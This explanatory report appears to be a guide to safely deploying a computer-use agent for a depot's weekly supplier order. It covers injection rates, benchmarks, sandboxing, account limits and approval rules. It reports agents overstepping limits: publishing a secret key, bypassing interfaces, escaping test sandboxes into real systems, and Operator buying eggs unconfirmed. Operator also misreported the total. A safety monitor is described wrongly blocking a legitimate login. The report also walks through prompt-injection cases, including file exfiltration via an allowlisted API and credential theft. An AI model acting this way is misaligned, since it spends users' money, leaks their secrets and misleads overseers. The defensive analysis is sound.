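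Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody has planted a trap. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that published a secret key along with the software project it was supposed to publish. Another downloaded 372 MB of audio when it had about 398 MB of disk space left. A third kept force-closing an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by using browser functions to read data that the application doesn't display.

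Such a shortcut is often harmless and may be quicker, but it can also get around a rule that holds clicks on "Place order".

### Obeying text on the page

Prompt injection works because the model receives its user's task and the content of the page together, and cannot reliably tell instructions from information. Seip and colleagues explain that the problem is worse on a screen than with structured tools. A tool can label one field as the supplier's price and another as a stranger's comment, but a screenshot contains only pixels, and an advertisement can include a button that looks like part of the portal.

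To show that the threat is real, Seip and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections. But *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the original study by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague (2026), reports that the crawl itself found 12,075 confirmed injections. These were on 9,676 pages from 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million. The researchers found the other 3,312 by searching for suspicious phrases in Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines connected to the internet. Dividing the combined total by 1.2 billion would therefore exaggerate how common injections are.

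In another respect the count is too low, because Khodayari and colleagues would have missed injections with unusual wording or inside images. They searched for 3,963 known phrases and then reviewed the matches by hand. The pages they crawled were also public, while the depot's agent mostly reads pages behind a login.

Only 13 of the injections were meant to extract secrets. The most common purpose, in 8,469 cases, was to make a model produce rubbish. In 4,093 cases it was to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content or personal data, and in 3,096 it was to expose automated visitors. Some injections had more than one purpose.

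About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in its code. An agent that reads the page's code could receive those, but one that works only from screenshots would not.

Google also searched a large public archive of web pages for prompt injections. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that most of those it found were experiments and pranks by individual site authors, but that malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

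Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing injections. The highest rate at which models obeyed the injections was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Most of the injections were crude and generic, and the models only had to write summaries, so we can infer little from these results about a skilled attacker who has studied the supplier's portal.

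A rate for one attempt also understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Repeating a failed message may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. The number of attempts behind an injection rate in a developer's system card (the safety report published with a model) therefore matters as much as the percentage. A single-attempt rate suits a page that the agent visits once and that nobody has tailored to the agent. If strangers can post any number of messages in the supplier's portal, the relevant rate for the depot is the one after many attempts by an attacker who adapts. Some designs reduce the danger by hiding untrusted text from the model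 that chooses the actions.

### What current scores measure

Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark. In the original OSWorld, a typical task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. Results on *OSWorld 2.0* are very different. Its tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours and usually involve more than one application. The table shows results for the three leading models at the benchmark's release in June 2026, each in its best set-up, with a limit of 500 steps.

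| Model | Tasks fully completed | Score with partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |

Partial credit is based on about 27 checkpoints per task. OpenAI later reported 72.6% for its newer GPT-6 Astra model, but that figure includes partial credit, so it isn't comparable with the 20.6%. For example, an order with the right filter, quantity and address but the wrong delivery date would pass three out of four checkpoints, even though the depot would still have no filters on Friday.

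Longer tasks are harder for agents to finish. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Agents also found 44.4% of the tasks that a skilled person finishes within half an hour hard, with an average partial score below 30%. Many of these hard tasks required quick reactions or a visual check of the result.

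The depot's weekly order takes a few minutes, so it is closer in length to the tasks in OSWorld-Verified than to those in its successor. But 83.5% is not a forecast for the supplier's portal, because no benchmark includes that portal.

The scores also contain errors. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures and judged that 15.3% had been scored wrongly (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had succeeded in 10.7% of the 150, and the task was impossible in 4.7%, for instance because it asked for the battery level of a machine without a battery. Among the recorded failures from OSWorld, 14.0% were successes. If the same share applied to the failures of Claude Opus 4.8, its score of 83.5% would rise by about two points. But the audit included only recorded failures, so it didn't measure how many recorded successes were false.

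For business software, the audit used WorkArena, a benchmark of tasks in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage requests and records. WorkArena's tests read the saved records and their fields. The reviewers confirmed 23 of the 24 recorded failures and couldn't settle the other. The sample is small, and could produce this result even if the tests were wrong about one in ten of the failures they record. Still, the result supports basing the depot's outcome check on the saved record.

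### How small errors add up

Much of the gap between short and long tasks has a simple mathematical cause. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps fail independently, its chance of getting all n steps right is p^n. Over 50 steps:

- at 99% per step, 0.99^50 ≈ 61%
- at 99.9% per step, 0.999^50 ≈ 95%

An agent that makes one mistake in a hundred steps may look excellent in a demonstration and still fail two orders in five.

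Real steps aren't independent, and this can make the result better or worse. If an agent handles 20 orders of 50 steps each and makes ten mistakes in those 1,000 steps, its error rate is 1% per step. If the mistakes occur at random, about eight orders fail, and the success rate is about 61%. If all ten happen in a single order because the agent got lost on one unusual page, only that order fails, and the success rate is 95%.

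An early mistake can spoil many later steps. If the agent misreads an item number at the start, it may do everything else perfectly and still order the wrong part. Long tasks also require the agent to remember what it read hundreds of steps ago, and *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents often lose such details.

The formula p^n predicts the published scores poorly. A success rate of 83.5% over about 30 steps implies 99.4% per step. When Claude Opus 4.8 could request only one action at a time, it averaged 190 steps per task on the longer benchmark. The formula predicts a 32% success rate for that many steps, but the agent completed 18.5% of tasks. When it could combine several actions in one reply, it made 482 tool calls per task. Counting each call as a step, the formula predicts 6%, but the agent completed 20.6%. The prediction depends heavily on what counts as a step, so p^n is better for showing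 why small errors matter than for estimating a particular agent's success.

Detecting errors and retrying can raise the success rate more than a better model would. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors. The remaining error rate is 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 61% to 95%. This works only if the agent or harness notices the error in time and the error can be repaired. That is the case for a wrong number in the quantity field, but a duplicate order may go unnoticed and be impossible to reverse.

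Detection also produces false alarms, which add up over a run. If 1% of an agent's clicks were wrong, blocking 87.4% of them with the click check by Liu and colleagues would raise the chance of a run of 50 clicks without a wrong one from 61% to about 94%. But the check also stops 11.2% of correct clicks, so it would interrupt each run five or six times on average, and only about one run in 400 would have no interruptions. If the depot applied the check only to the final click on "Place order", it could expect about six false alarms a year, which a clerk could handle.

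### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A demonstration shows that an agent can complete a task, but the depot needs it to do so every Monday. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the agent will succeed at least once in three attempts 99.9% of the time, but on all three only 73% of the time. The chance of 52 correct weekly orders in a row is 0.4%. Even at 99% per order, the chance is 59%.

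A benchmark average doesn't show which of these matters. An agent that scores 90% may complete the same nine tasks out of ten every time and always fail the tenth, or it may fail each task occasionally. In the first case, the depot could find out whether its order is among the nine and, if so, largely rely on the agent. In the second, every order carries some risk. Averaging several runs, as Jia and colleagues did, makes a score steadier but doesn't distinguish between the two cases. That requires repeating each task and reporting the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeded.

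The depot can do this with its own order, either in a test account, if the supplier provides one, or by stopping before the final click. It would need many repetitions, because even after 52 correct orders in a row, the failure rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence, or about three bad orders a year.

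## What does a sandbox contain, and what does it leave exposed?

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes get an order wrong, so the depot also has to limit the damage. A sandbox limits damage to the depot's own computers, files and passwords, but it does little to protect the depot's account with the supplier. If the agent is signed in and presses "Place order", the supplier receives a real order, however well isolated the browser is.

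### OpenAI's isolated desktop

OpenAI publishes a small isolated desktop that developers can run on their own computers. The agent's job is to type a one-line dispatch note in a text editor and save it. The set-up uses Docker, a widely used program for running containers. One container, the guest, holds a Linux desktop with the editor. Another holds a viewer that shows this desktop in the developer's browser. Without the lines that build the containers, the configuration comes down to something like this:

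```yaml
services:
  desktop:                  # the guest, where the agent works
    networks: [inside]
  viewer:                   # shows the guest to the developer
    networks: [inside, outside]
    ports: ["127.0.0.1:6080:6080"]
networks:
  inside:
    internal: true          # no route to the internet
  outside: {}
```

The guest is only on the inside network, so an agent that obeys a malicious instruction can't send anything to a website. The viewer is on both networks so that the developer can watch. Its address is 127.0.0.1, so only the computer running the viewer can connect to it.

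The guest also gets no files or credentials from the developer's computer, and no access to the Docker socket, which programs use to send commands to Docker. A program with access to the socket could make Docker start another container with all of the computer's files inside, which would defeat the isolation. Only the harness, which runs outside the guest, reads the model's API key.

The harness accepts only three inputs: the fixed note, Select All and Save. It then reads the saved file directly to check the result. It does not start if the note already exists, because a file from an earlier run would pass the check. The depot's outcome check needs the same precaution, because last Monday's order could otherwise pass it.

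This set-up suits one trusted person at one computer. The viewer has no password, so anyone else with an account on that computer could open it and take control of the desktop. For a deployed service, OpenAI tells developers to authenticate each session and restrict outbound traffic. The isolation also doesn't hide the screen from OpenAI, the model's vendor, because the harness sends it every screenshot.

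Isolation matters more when the model writes scripts. Generated code should run in a disposable container or virtual machine, separate from the harness that calls the model. A developer might instead try to confine a script within the harness's own process. In the JavaScript runtime Node.js, the `vm` module can give the script a separate set of variables. In Python, the developer can remove dangerous functions from the variables the script can see. OpenAI warns that neither method is a security boundary. A script that got past them would have all the harness's powers, including use of its API key.

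The deadline has to apply there too, because a script can keep running after the client's 30-second wait ends. If the harness treated the timeout as the end of the script and started another, both scripts could be typing into the same order form.

### Adapting it to the supplier's portal

The depot's agent needs the internet, so the depot can't use this configuration unchanged. It has to allow one connection to the supplier and decide what information the agent may send over it.

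A fresh browser profile has no cookies, saved passwords or browsing history. In the clerk's everyday profile, an agent misled by a message in the portal could open the clerk's email, where the clerk is already signed in. In a fresh profile it would reach a login page. OpenAI also recommends disabling browser extensions and access to local files where possible.

The browser can also inherit secrets from the program that starts it. Developers often keep API keys in environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. OpenAI's examples start the browser with no environment variables. If the agent needs a file, such as this week's order list, the depot can share a read-only folder containing only that file, which prevents the agent from changing the file but not from copying it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists common files, including `.env`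 and `.npmrc`, that can expose passwords or keys even in a read-only folder.

The depot would put the supplier's portal on its network allowlist, along with any other addresses the portal needs, such as a separate sign-in page. But listing a site gives the agent access to everything that site offers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this weakness in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy (the program that relays and filters the sandbox's traffic) let the upload through because the API was on the allowlist.

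Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests carrying the session's own token. The depot can't add such a check to somebody else's portal. If the portal has a message form, the agent can put anything it has read into a message, so it is safest to keep price lists and other customers' details out of the sandbox.

A simple proxy may also let traffic reach a site that isn't permitted. Anthropic says its lightweight sandbox checks the site name given by the program inside, without decrypting the traffic. Code in the sandbox may be able to give a permitted name and reach a different site behind it, a technique called domain fronting. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic gives a stronger guarantee, but the depot must install and manage security certificates for it.

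Credentials are easier to protect when the agent calls an API. The agent sends the request without a key, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds it. With a portal, the harness can type the password before it takes the first screenshot for the model, or a clerk can sign in and then give the agent the session. In either case the model never sees the password, but it can still do whatever the signed-in account can do.

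An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why secrets should be kept out of an agent's reach. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. One step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts, though that rate is for a single prompt and doesn't carry over to other attacks. The instruction came from the user, so there was no obvious reason to treat it as an attack. A sandbox without the file, or without a route to that address, would have stopped the theft even when Claude followed the instruction.

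Limits on steps, time and cost stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. Limits on memory and the number of processes stop a faulty script. Anthropic's sample container, for example, allows two gigabytes of memory and 100 processes. None of these limits prevents an agent from placing a wrong order, because that takes only one click.

The harness should delete the container after every run, including failed ones. This removes downloaded files, cookies and any malicious instructions the agent saved. Anthropic warns that an injection stored in an agent's memory or working folder loads again each time the agent starts. The harness has to copy out the screenshots and logs before deleting the container, or nobody will be able to investigate a disputed order. It should also sign out of the portal, because deleting the browser may leave the session open on the supplier's server.

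### When the isolation is incomplete

A sandbox may cover less than its owner thinks. According to Anthropic's comparison of sandboxes, the one built into Claude Code restricts only the shell commands Claude runs, while Claude Code's file tools and MCP servers still run directly on the user's computer. The other options in that comparison enclose the whole program.

Two AI companies reported serious sandbox failures in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models under test gained access to the real systems of three organisations because a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and then broke into another company's systems. Both companies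 were testing the models' hacking skills, so the depot can't use these cases to estimate how often an ordering agent would leave its sandbox.

They are a good reason to test the isolation before relying on it. From inside the sandbox, the depot's technician can try to open a site that isn't on the allowlist, read a file on the host computer, and connect to the office printer. All three attempts should fail. The technician should repeat them after every configuration change.

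### Containers, virtual machines and hosted browsers

Containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so malicious code that exploits a flaw in the kernel could escape from the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the same flaw doesn't directly expose the host, although the software that runs the virtual machine can have flaws too. gVisor is a middle option that intercepts a container's system calls (requests from a program to the kernel) and handles most of them itself.

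| Environment | What separates the agent from the host | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network | Shares the host's kernel; careless settings weaken it |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute for most of the kernel's work | Opening and closing many files can be 10 to 200 times slower |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel | Usually more memory and a slower start |
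| Hosted browser or desktop | It runs on a provider's computers | The provider handles the session under its own data policy |

Virtual machines vary widely in startup time and memory use. Anthropic reports that Firecracker, a stripped-down type, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory. A full graphical desktop needs much more than that, whatever it runs in.

If the depot's agent only clicks and types on one supplier's site, a carefully configured container is probably enough. A virtual machine or gVisor is worth the trouble when the model writes its own scripts or opens files from strangers, because hostile code could then run inside the sandbox.

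Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products was dependable, but the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. This is the company's own account, but it supports using established components at the depot and writing as little security software as possible.

Strong isolation can also make problems harder to detect. Corporate security software on the host can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, though it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Cowork at first ran entirely inside the virtual machine, so the whole product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and kept code execution inside. The depot could divide its system the same way, so that the harness can still report a fault when the browser's container crashes.

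With a hosted browser, the provider maintains the sandbox. OpenAI lists integrations with Browserbase, Browser Use, Daytona and E2B. Google offers a browser in a container, currently in preview. The harness controls the browser through an API or a standard browser-automation connection while a person watches a live view. A company that wants to keep the work on its own servers can use Agent Sandbox, which gives each agent a separate desktop or browser and runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers.

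A hosted session keeps the agent away from the depot's computers, but the depot still has to set the network rules. OpenAI also advises setting a session timeout, closing the session even when a run fails, and checking the provider's dashboard if the clean-up fails. Otherwise a browser signed in to the supplier's portal could stay open, and the provider might keep charging for it.

### Working on the user's real desktop

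Some products don't isolate the agent. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that the feature has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". This is convenient because the programs and files the user needs are already there. Protection comes from permissions and supervision rather than isolation.

In Claude Code's command-line version on macOS, Claude must ask permission the first time it uses an application in a session. The request warns the user if the application has wide powers. Approving Finder, for instance, lets Claude read or write any file. Anthropic also limits Claude's control by type of application. Claude can view browsers and trading platforms but not operate them. It can click but not type in terminals and programming tools, and it has full control of everything else. The depot's clerk therefore couldn't use this feature to place the order in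 a browser, because Claude would need its separate Chrome extension for that.

While Claude works, the software hides every other application except the user's terminal, which stays visible but is excluded from screenshots. Pressing Escape stops Claude at once. The software intercepts that key press, so an injected instruction can't use it to dismiss a warning. Only one session can control the computer at a time.

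OpenAI bars Codex from operating terminals, where it could bypass its own security rules, and from approving administrator or privacy prompts. If a user chooses "Always allow" for an application, Codex no longer asks before using it.

These measures reduce the number of applications an agent can affect, but they don't limit what it does inside an approved one. An approved application can also open an unapproved one. In Anthropic's example, a link in an email opens in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening, and opening a link can be enough to confirm a request or unsubscribe from a service.

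A stop key helps only if somebody is watching and presses it before the agent clicks. Permission requests also help only if the user understands what they allow. Anthropic therefore concludes that people who can't judge an agent's commands need a fixed boundary rather than repeated permission requests. That applies to the depot's clerk, who knows filters and suppliers but may not know what access to Finder allows.

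### Ambient authority, and a desktop that can be copied

The real desktop is dangerous because an agent inherits every privilege of the session it uses, whether or not the task requires it. Security researchers call this ambient authority. An agent that opens the clerk's browser to order filters can also use the clerk's email and payroll accounts if they are signed in.

Huang and colleagues measured how much of this access goes unused by recording what people and agents used while working on OSWorld's desktop tasks. An ordinary computer offered more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files, but both people and agents used about a quarter of the system calls and a tiny fraction of the files.

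TClone, their system for copying an agent's workspace, also uses such recordings to restrict agents. It records a person using an application and turns the files, devices and system calls involved into an allowlist for the agent. The operating system enforces the list, and the agent has no part in writing it. A browser restricted this way could no longer read the clerk's cloud passwords or private folders. The recordings are incomplete, however, because agents also use scripts and automation tools that people don't. Installing software or changing system settings needs a separate policy.

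TClone forks, or copies, a running desktop by briefly pausing it, recording its programs and windows, and recreating them in a new container. The copy and the original share memory, and only the parts that either one changes take up extra space. The agent works in the copy, and the user then adopts or discards the result.

Speed matters because an agent may need a new copy before every risky step. Huang and colleagues report that TClone makes copies up to 4.9 times as fast as KVM, a system for running virtual machines, and up to 3.4 times as fast as CRIU, which saves and restores running containers. Whole tasks finished up to 1.9 times as fast as with KVM and up to 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU. With 16 copies running, TClone took about 10 seconds to make a copy and CRIU took more than 50. The tests measured time and memory, not how often copying or the restricted file lists would prevent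 harm.

Discarding a copy can't withdraw an order, so TClone can hold back outside actions by restricting the copy's network access or waiting for approval. But its allowlists can't permit a stock check on the portal while blocking an order, because both use the same browser, files and site, and only the supplier's system can distinguish them.

### Limits on the account

The most dependable spending limits are therefore those set in the account the agent uses. If the supplier's server rejects an action, the agent can't get round that by clicking somewhere else or using a hidden browser function, unless the server has a flaw.

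The depot should start by giving the agent its own login. The supplier's records will then show which orders the agent placed, and the depot can block the agent without locking out the clerk. Anthropic does something similar in Cowork, where each session gets a token with reduced permissions that can be cancelled without affecting the user's credentials.

That login should have the fewest permissions the job allows. An agent that compares prices needs only a read-only role. Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. A read-only agent can still reveal what it reads, so it still needs the network allowlist. An ordering agent needs permission to create orders and little else, as with a narrow API credential.

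A spending cap limits the cost of the mistakes that remain. Suppose 40 filters cost €1,140. A cap of €1,500 per order would stop an order for 400, which would cost €11,400, but it would allow two separate orders for 40. A cap of €1,500 per week would stop the second, since together they cost €2,280. Neither cap would catch an order for HF-2270 instead of HF-2207 if the two filters cost about the same. If the portal has no caps, the depot could ask the supplier to lower the depot's credit limit or to phone before accepting a large order.

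Some suppliers provide a test system, where the agent can press "Place order" without ordering real filters. The test and live portals may look identical, so the depot should use separate logins and allow each sandbox to open only one portal. It should also confirm that the test system is cut off from the warehouse and doesn't email real people. Success on the test system is encouraging but doesn't prove that the agent will work on the live portal, which may be slower or may have changed since the supplier made the copy.

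The most useful feature for a weekly order is a draft state. The agent's login can fill the basket and save it as a draft, but only the clerk's login can submit it. The clerk can then correct any mistake the agent makes in the form before submitting the order. Even if the harness fails to recognise the "Place order" button and lets the agent click it, the supplier's server will reject the click. The depot should check what saving a draft does in the supplier's portal, because it may reserve stock or notify the supplier's sales staff. The price may also change before the clerk submits the order.

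Many portals offer a single login with full permissions and no draft orders or order limits. The supplier's server will then accept any order the agent submits, so the approval gate in the depot's own harness has to stop the wrong ones.

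## Which actions should wait for approval?

The depot needs a way to pick out the few actions that a person should review. If its approval gate held every click, a clerk would have to approve dozens of harmless steps to buy one box of filters.

### What makes an action consequential

Whether an action is consequential depends on what it changes. The depot can ask six questions about each one:

- Can somebody undo the effect, and at what cost?
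- Does the effect reach anyone outside the organisation?
- Does it spend or commit money?
- Does it disclose data to someone who didn't have it?
- Does it change who can use an account, or what they can do there?
- Does it speak for someone, for example by sending a message or accepting a contract?

Pressing "Place order" should wait for approval because it commits money and makes an agreement with another company. But one "yes" isn't always enough to justify an approval, so the depot also has to consider how much harm the action could do. Searching the portal for HF-2207 is strictly a disclosure, because it tells the supplier what the depot is interested in, but nobody would want to approve each search.

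The first question is harder than it looks, because people can undo a mistake only if they notice it in time. Before releasing Operator, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe. They included an email to the wrong person, the wrong item in a food order, and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. Correcting a reminder takes seconds, but that doesn't help a user who finds out after missing the dose. Similarly, a clerk can easily correct the depot's delivery address on Monday, but not after the lorry has left.

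### Why the type of input doesn't settle it

The harness receives clicks and keystrokes, but a click at the same coordinates can open a menu on one page and send a payment on the next. A rule such as "clicks need approval and typing doesn't" would treat both clicks the same way.

Typing can also submit text. In Google's format, a request to type text can include an instruction to press Enter afterwards. This is off by default for the current models, but it was on by default for the older Gemini 2.5 model. Pressing Enter starts a search in a search box, and it may send the message in a chat window.

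Even opening a page can disclose data, because a web address can contain it. If an injected instruction makes the agent open an address that ends with the depot's account number, the site's owner receives the number without the agent submitting a form or clicking a button. The harness must therefore check the target of the input, the page it is on and the values involved.

### OpenAI's three levels

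OpenAI sorts risky actions by how much the user has to do.

The strictest level is the hand-off. It covers bypassing a paywall or a safety barrier, such as a browser's warning about an insecure connection, and the final step of changing a password.

At the middle level, the agent must ask immediately before it acts. This applies to financial transactions, messages and other submissions to third parties, deleting data, changing permissions, creating API keys and installing software. It also applies to medical-care actions, subscribing to notifications and solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors. Changing the computer's own password is also at this level, which is hard to reconcile with the hand-off rule for passwords. The depot should follow the stricter rule for both.

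At the lowest level, pre-approval is enough. This level covers logging in, uploading and renaming files, passing an age check and accepting a browser's permission prompt. If the user's original instruction is unclear, the agent still has to ask.

An order needs confirmation even when the clerk has asked the agent to place it, probably because the clerk doesn't yet know the final price, the delivery date or whether the agent has filled in the form correctly. When the clerk asks the agent to log in, there is little left to confirm.

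Permission must also come from the user's own words. OpenAI treats pasted text, emails and uploaded documents as untrusted, even when the user supplied them. If the clerk gives the agent an order list with the footer "send a copy to our new accounts office", the clerk has asked for the order but hasn't approved sending the copy.

For most actions, OpenAI wants the agent to ask for approval as late as possible, but it wants the agent to ask before typing sensitive data into a form, because typing already counts as transmission. This is sensible, since a web page can read a field before anyone presses "Submit". OpenAI's definition of sensitive data is broad and includes contact information, so on a strict reading the agent would have to ask before typing the clerk's phone number into the delivery form. The depot can avoid this by naming the data and its purpose in the instruction, such as "Use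 the depot's address and my work number on the supplier's order form."

### Google's seven categories and its sample instruction

Google has built seven safety policies into its current models:

1. payments, retail checkout and regulated goods
2. changes to health, financial or government records
3. emails, chat messages and drafts
4. new accounts on websites
5. changes to files, data sharing and deletion of stored data
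6. cookie banners and privacy prompts
7. terms of service and other binding agreements

A developer can switch off some of these policies. Google's example is an agent that archives old log files, for which the fifth policy would be a nuisance. But switching off a policy only sets a preference, and Google warns that the model may still require confirmation.

Google also offers developers a sample instruction for the model that covers more than the seven policies. It tells the agent to do all the preparation, enter everything on the screen, and stop before the final irreversible click. For a transfer, the agent would open the payment page, enter the recipient and the amount, and ask before pressing "Send". This works well for the depot's order because the clerk can see the completed form.

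Stopping just before submission works less well for sensitive data. If the agent types a bank account number and then stops, the number is already in the other company's form. Google's sample lists revealing a bank account number among the actions that need confirmation, but it doesn't specify whether the agent should ask before typing the number or before submitting it. A developer who uses the sample should add OpenAI's rule.

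### Where the lists disagree

The table compares six common actions.

| Action | OpenAI | Google's seven policies | Google's sample instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Pre-approval is enough | Not named | Ask first |
| Solving a CAPTCHA | Ask each time | Not named | Never solve it; ask the user |
| Accepting a cookie banner | Not named | The user takes over | Ask first |
| Uploading a file | Pre-approval is enough | Covered as data sharing | Ask first |
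| Making a purchase | Ask each time | Block or ask | Ask before the final click |
| Sending a message | Ask each time | Agent may not send on its own | Ask before the final click |

The companies agree that purchases and messages, which affect another party and are hard to undo, should wait for approval. They disagree mainly about actions that matter only in some settings.

Logging in changes nothing by itself, but it lets the agent do anything the account can do. Under OpenAI's rule, a user who sends the agent to a site is taken to accept this. Google's sample requires the user to accept it explicitly. The depot sends the agent to the same portal every week with its own restricted login, so asking each time would add little.

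An agent that accepts a cookie banner consents to something in the user's name, even though accepting costs nothing and is usually easy to reverse. Anthropic's guidance of September 2025 took a similar view to Google's. It advised having a person confirm anything that requires affirmative consent, such as cookies, financial transactions and terms of service. The depot could settle this once by telling the agent to reject optional cookies on the supplier's site.

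The user's permission may not be enough for an agent to solve a CAPTCHA. The site's owner put the puzzle there to keep out automated visitors, and the clerk can't waive it on the owner's behalf. OpenAI lets the agent solve it once the user agrees. Under Google's sample, the agent must not solve it but must ask for confirmation "to proceed", so it's unclear who solves the puzzle. Handing the puzzle to the clerk avoids the problem, although the depot should also check whether the supplier permits agents at all.

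OpenAI's treatment of uploads seems too lenient when judged by the six questions. A file can't be recalled once it reaches another company, and it may contain more than the user remembers, as with the delivery instructions that had a password at the bottom. Pre-approval is reasonable if the clerk has named both the file and the recipient, but a general instruction such as "Send them whatever they need" shouldn't count as pre-approval.

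### Letting the acting model decide

The simplest way to apply these lists while the agent works is to let the model that operates the portal decide when to ask for approval. OpenAI lets developers write a confirmation policy for this, based on how much risk they accept. The depot's policy might include "ask before saving a new delivery address".

The model can consider the whole page and the purpose of the task, so it can recognise a risk nobody listed in advance. Suppose the supplier replaces "Place order" with a button labelled "Continue", which places a binding order according to the small print above it. A model that reads the small print will stop for approval, even though a rule that looks for "Place order" would miss the button.

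If the model decides when to request approval, the error that leads to a wrong action can also stop it from making the request. For example, it may mistake the final page for a preview and continue without approval. An injected message such as "the buyer has already approved this" could also mislead it into continuing.

In February 2025, Operator failed to ask for confirmation before buying a dozen eggs. Its user, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, described the purchase in an account republished by the NZ Herald. He had asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and had logged it in to grocery services where his credit cards were saved. It first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. It then moved to Instacart, a grocery delivery service, and bought a dozen for $13.19 while Fowler was away from his computer. Delivery, a tip and other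 fees brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone.

Operator also reported the wrong total, $19.68. Had it asked for confirmation, it might have asked Fowler to approve the wrong amount.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, dates the purchase to 7 February, about two weeks after Operator's release. Its entry is based on a single press report, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. But OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

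This was consistent with the company's own tests across 20 categories of risky action, in which Operator failed to request about 8% of the confirmations it should have. OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. It doesn't explain the calculation, and a reduction of that size would require users to notice nearly every mistake they were asked to confirm. For some tasks, such as banking transactions, OpenAI trained Operator to refuse instead of asking for confirmation. Operator refused banking transactions in 94% of test cases.

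Two later OpenAI system cards give separate results for the most serious actions. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers Operator's successor, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a model from April 2026.

| Model | Confirmations in general | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | not reported | not reported |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
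| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The general confirmation rate barely changed in 15 months, though the tests may have changed too much for a fair comparison. The 2025 card lists the original Operator model at 90.8% instead of 92%. OpenAI also thinks the 91.0% figure is too low, because the test wrongly counted many confirmations as missing.

The results for payments are much better. If they carried over to the depot, a purchase like Fowler's would be very rare. A score of 100% may be rounded, so the miss rate could still be almost 0.5%, or about one unconfirmed purchase every four years for a weekly order. But OpenAI ran these tests on its own tasks, and it doesn't give the number of tasks behind the 2026 figures. Unnecessary questions also don't lower the scores, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%.

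### Adding a separate classifier

A second system can check each action the acting model proposes. Google's `safety_decision` works this way and includes a short explanation. The check runs whether or not the acting model requests approval, and the depot doesn't have to write or maintain it.

Its categories are general, however. It may recognise a checkout page, but it has no information that the depot buys 40 filters a week and never 400, or that a new delivery address is more suspicious than a new delivery date. Google gives no rate of missed actions in its guide. The developer also has to connect the decision to a real person. Google's sample function prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. It is a placeholder, but a developer who copied it unchanged would approve everything.

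Anthropic's September 2025 guidance describes a classifier with a narrower purpose. When it finds a possible prompt injection in a screenshot, it steers Claude to ask the user before the next action. This helps when someone has tampered with the page, but it wouldn't help if the agent mistakenly entered 400 in an order form's quantity field, because nothing on the form would look suspicious. Developers whose agents run without a person present can ask Anthropic to turn the check off.

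Classifiers also raise false alarms. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a test in which ChatGPT agent tried to fill a shopping cart at Harris Teeter, an American grocery chain owned by Kroger. The login page was on Kroger's website, and the agent's browser blocked it as irrelevant to the conversation, so the agent gave up. The newsletter attributes this to an overactive safety monitor. The depot could have the same problem with a supplier that uses another company's sign-in page.

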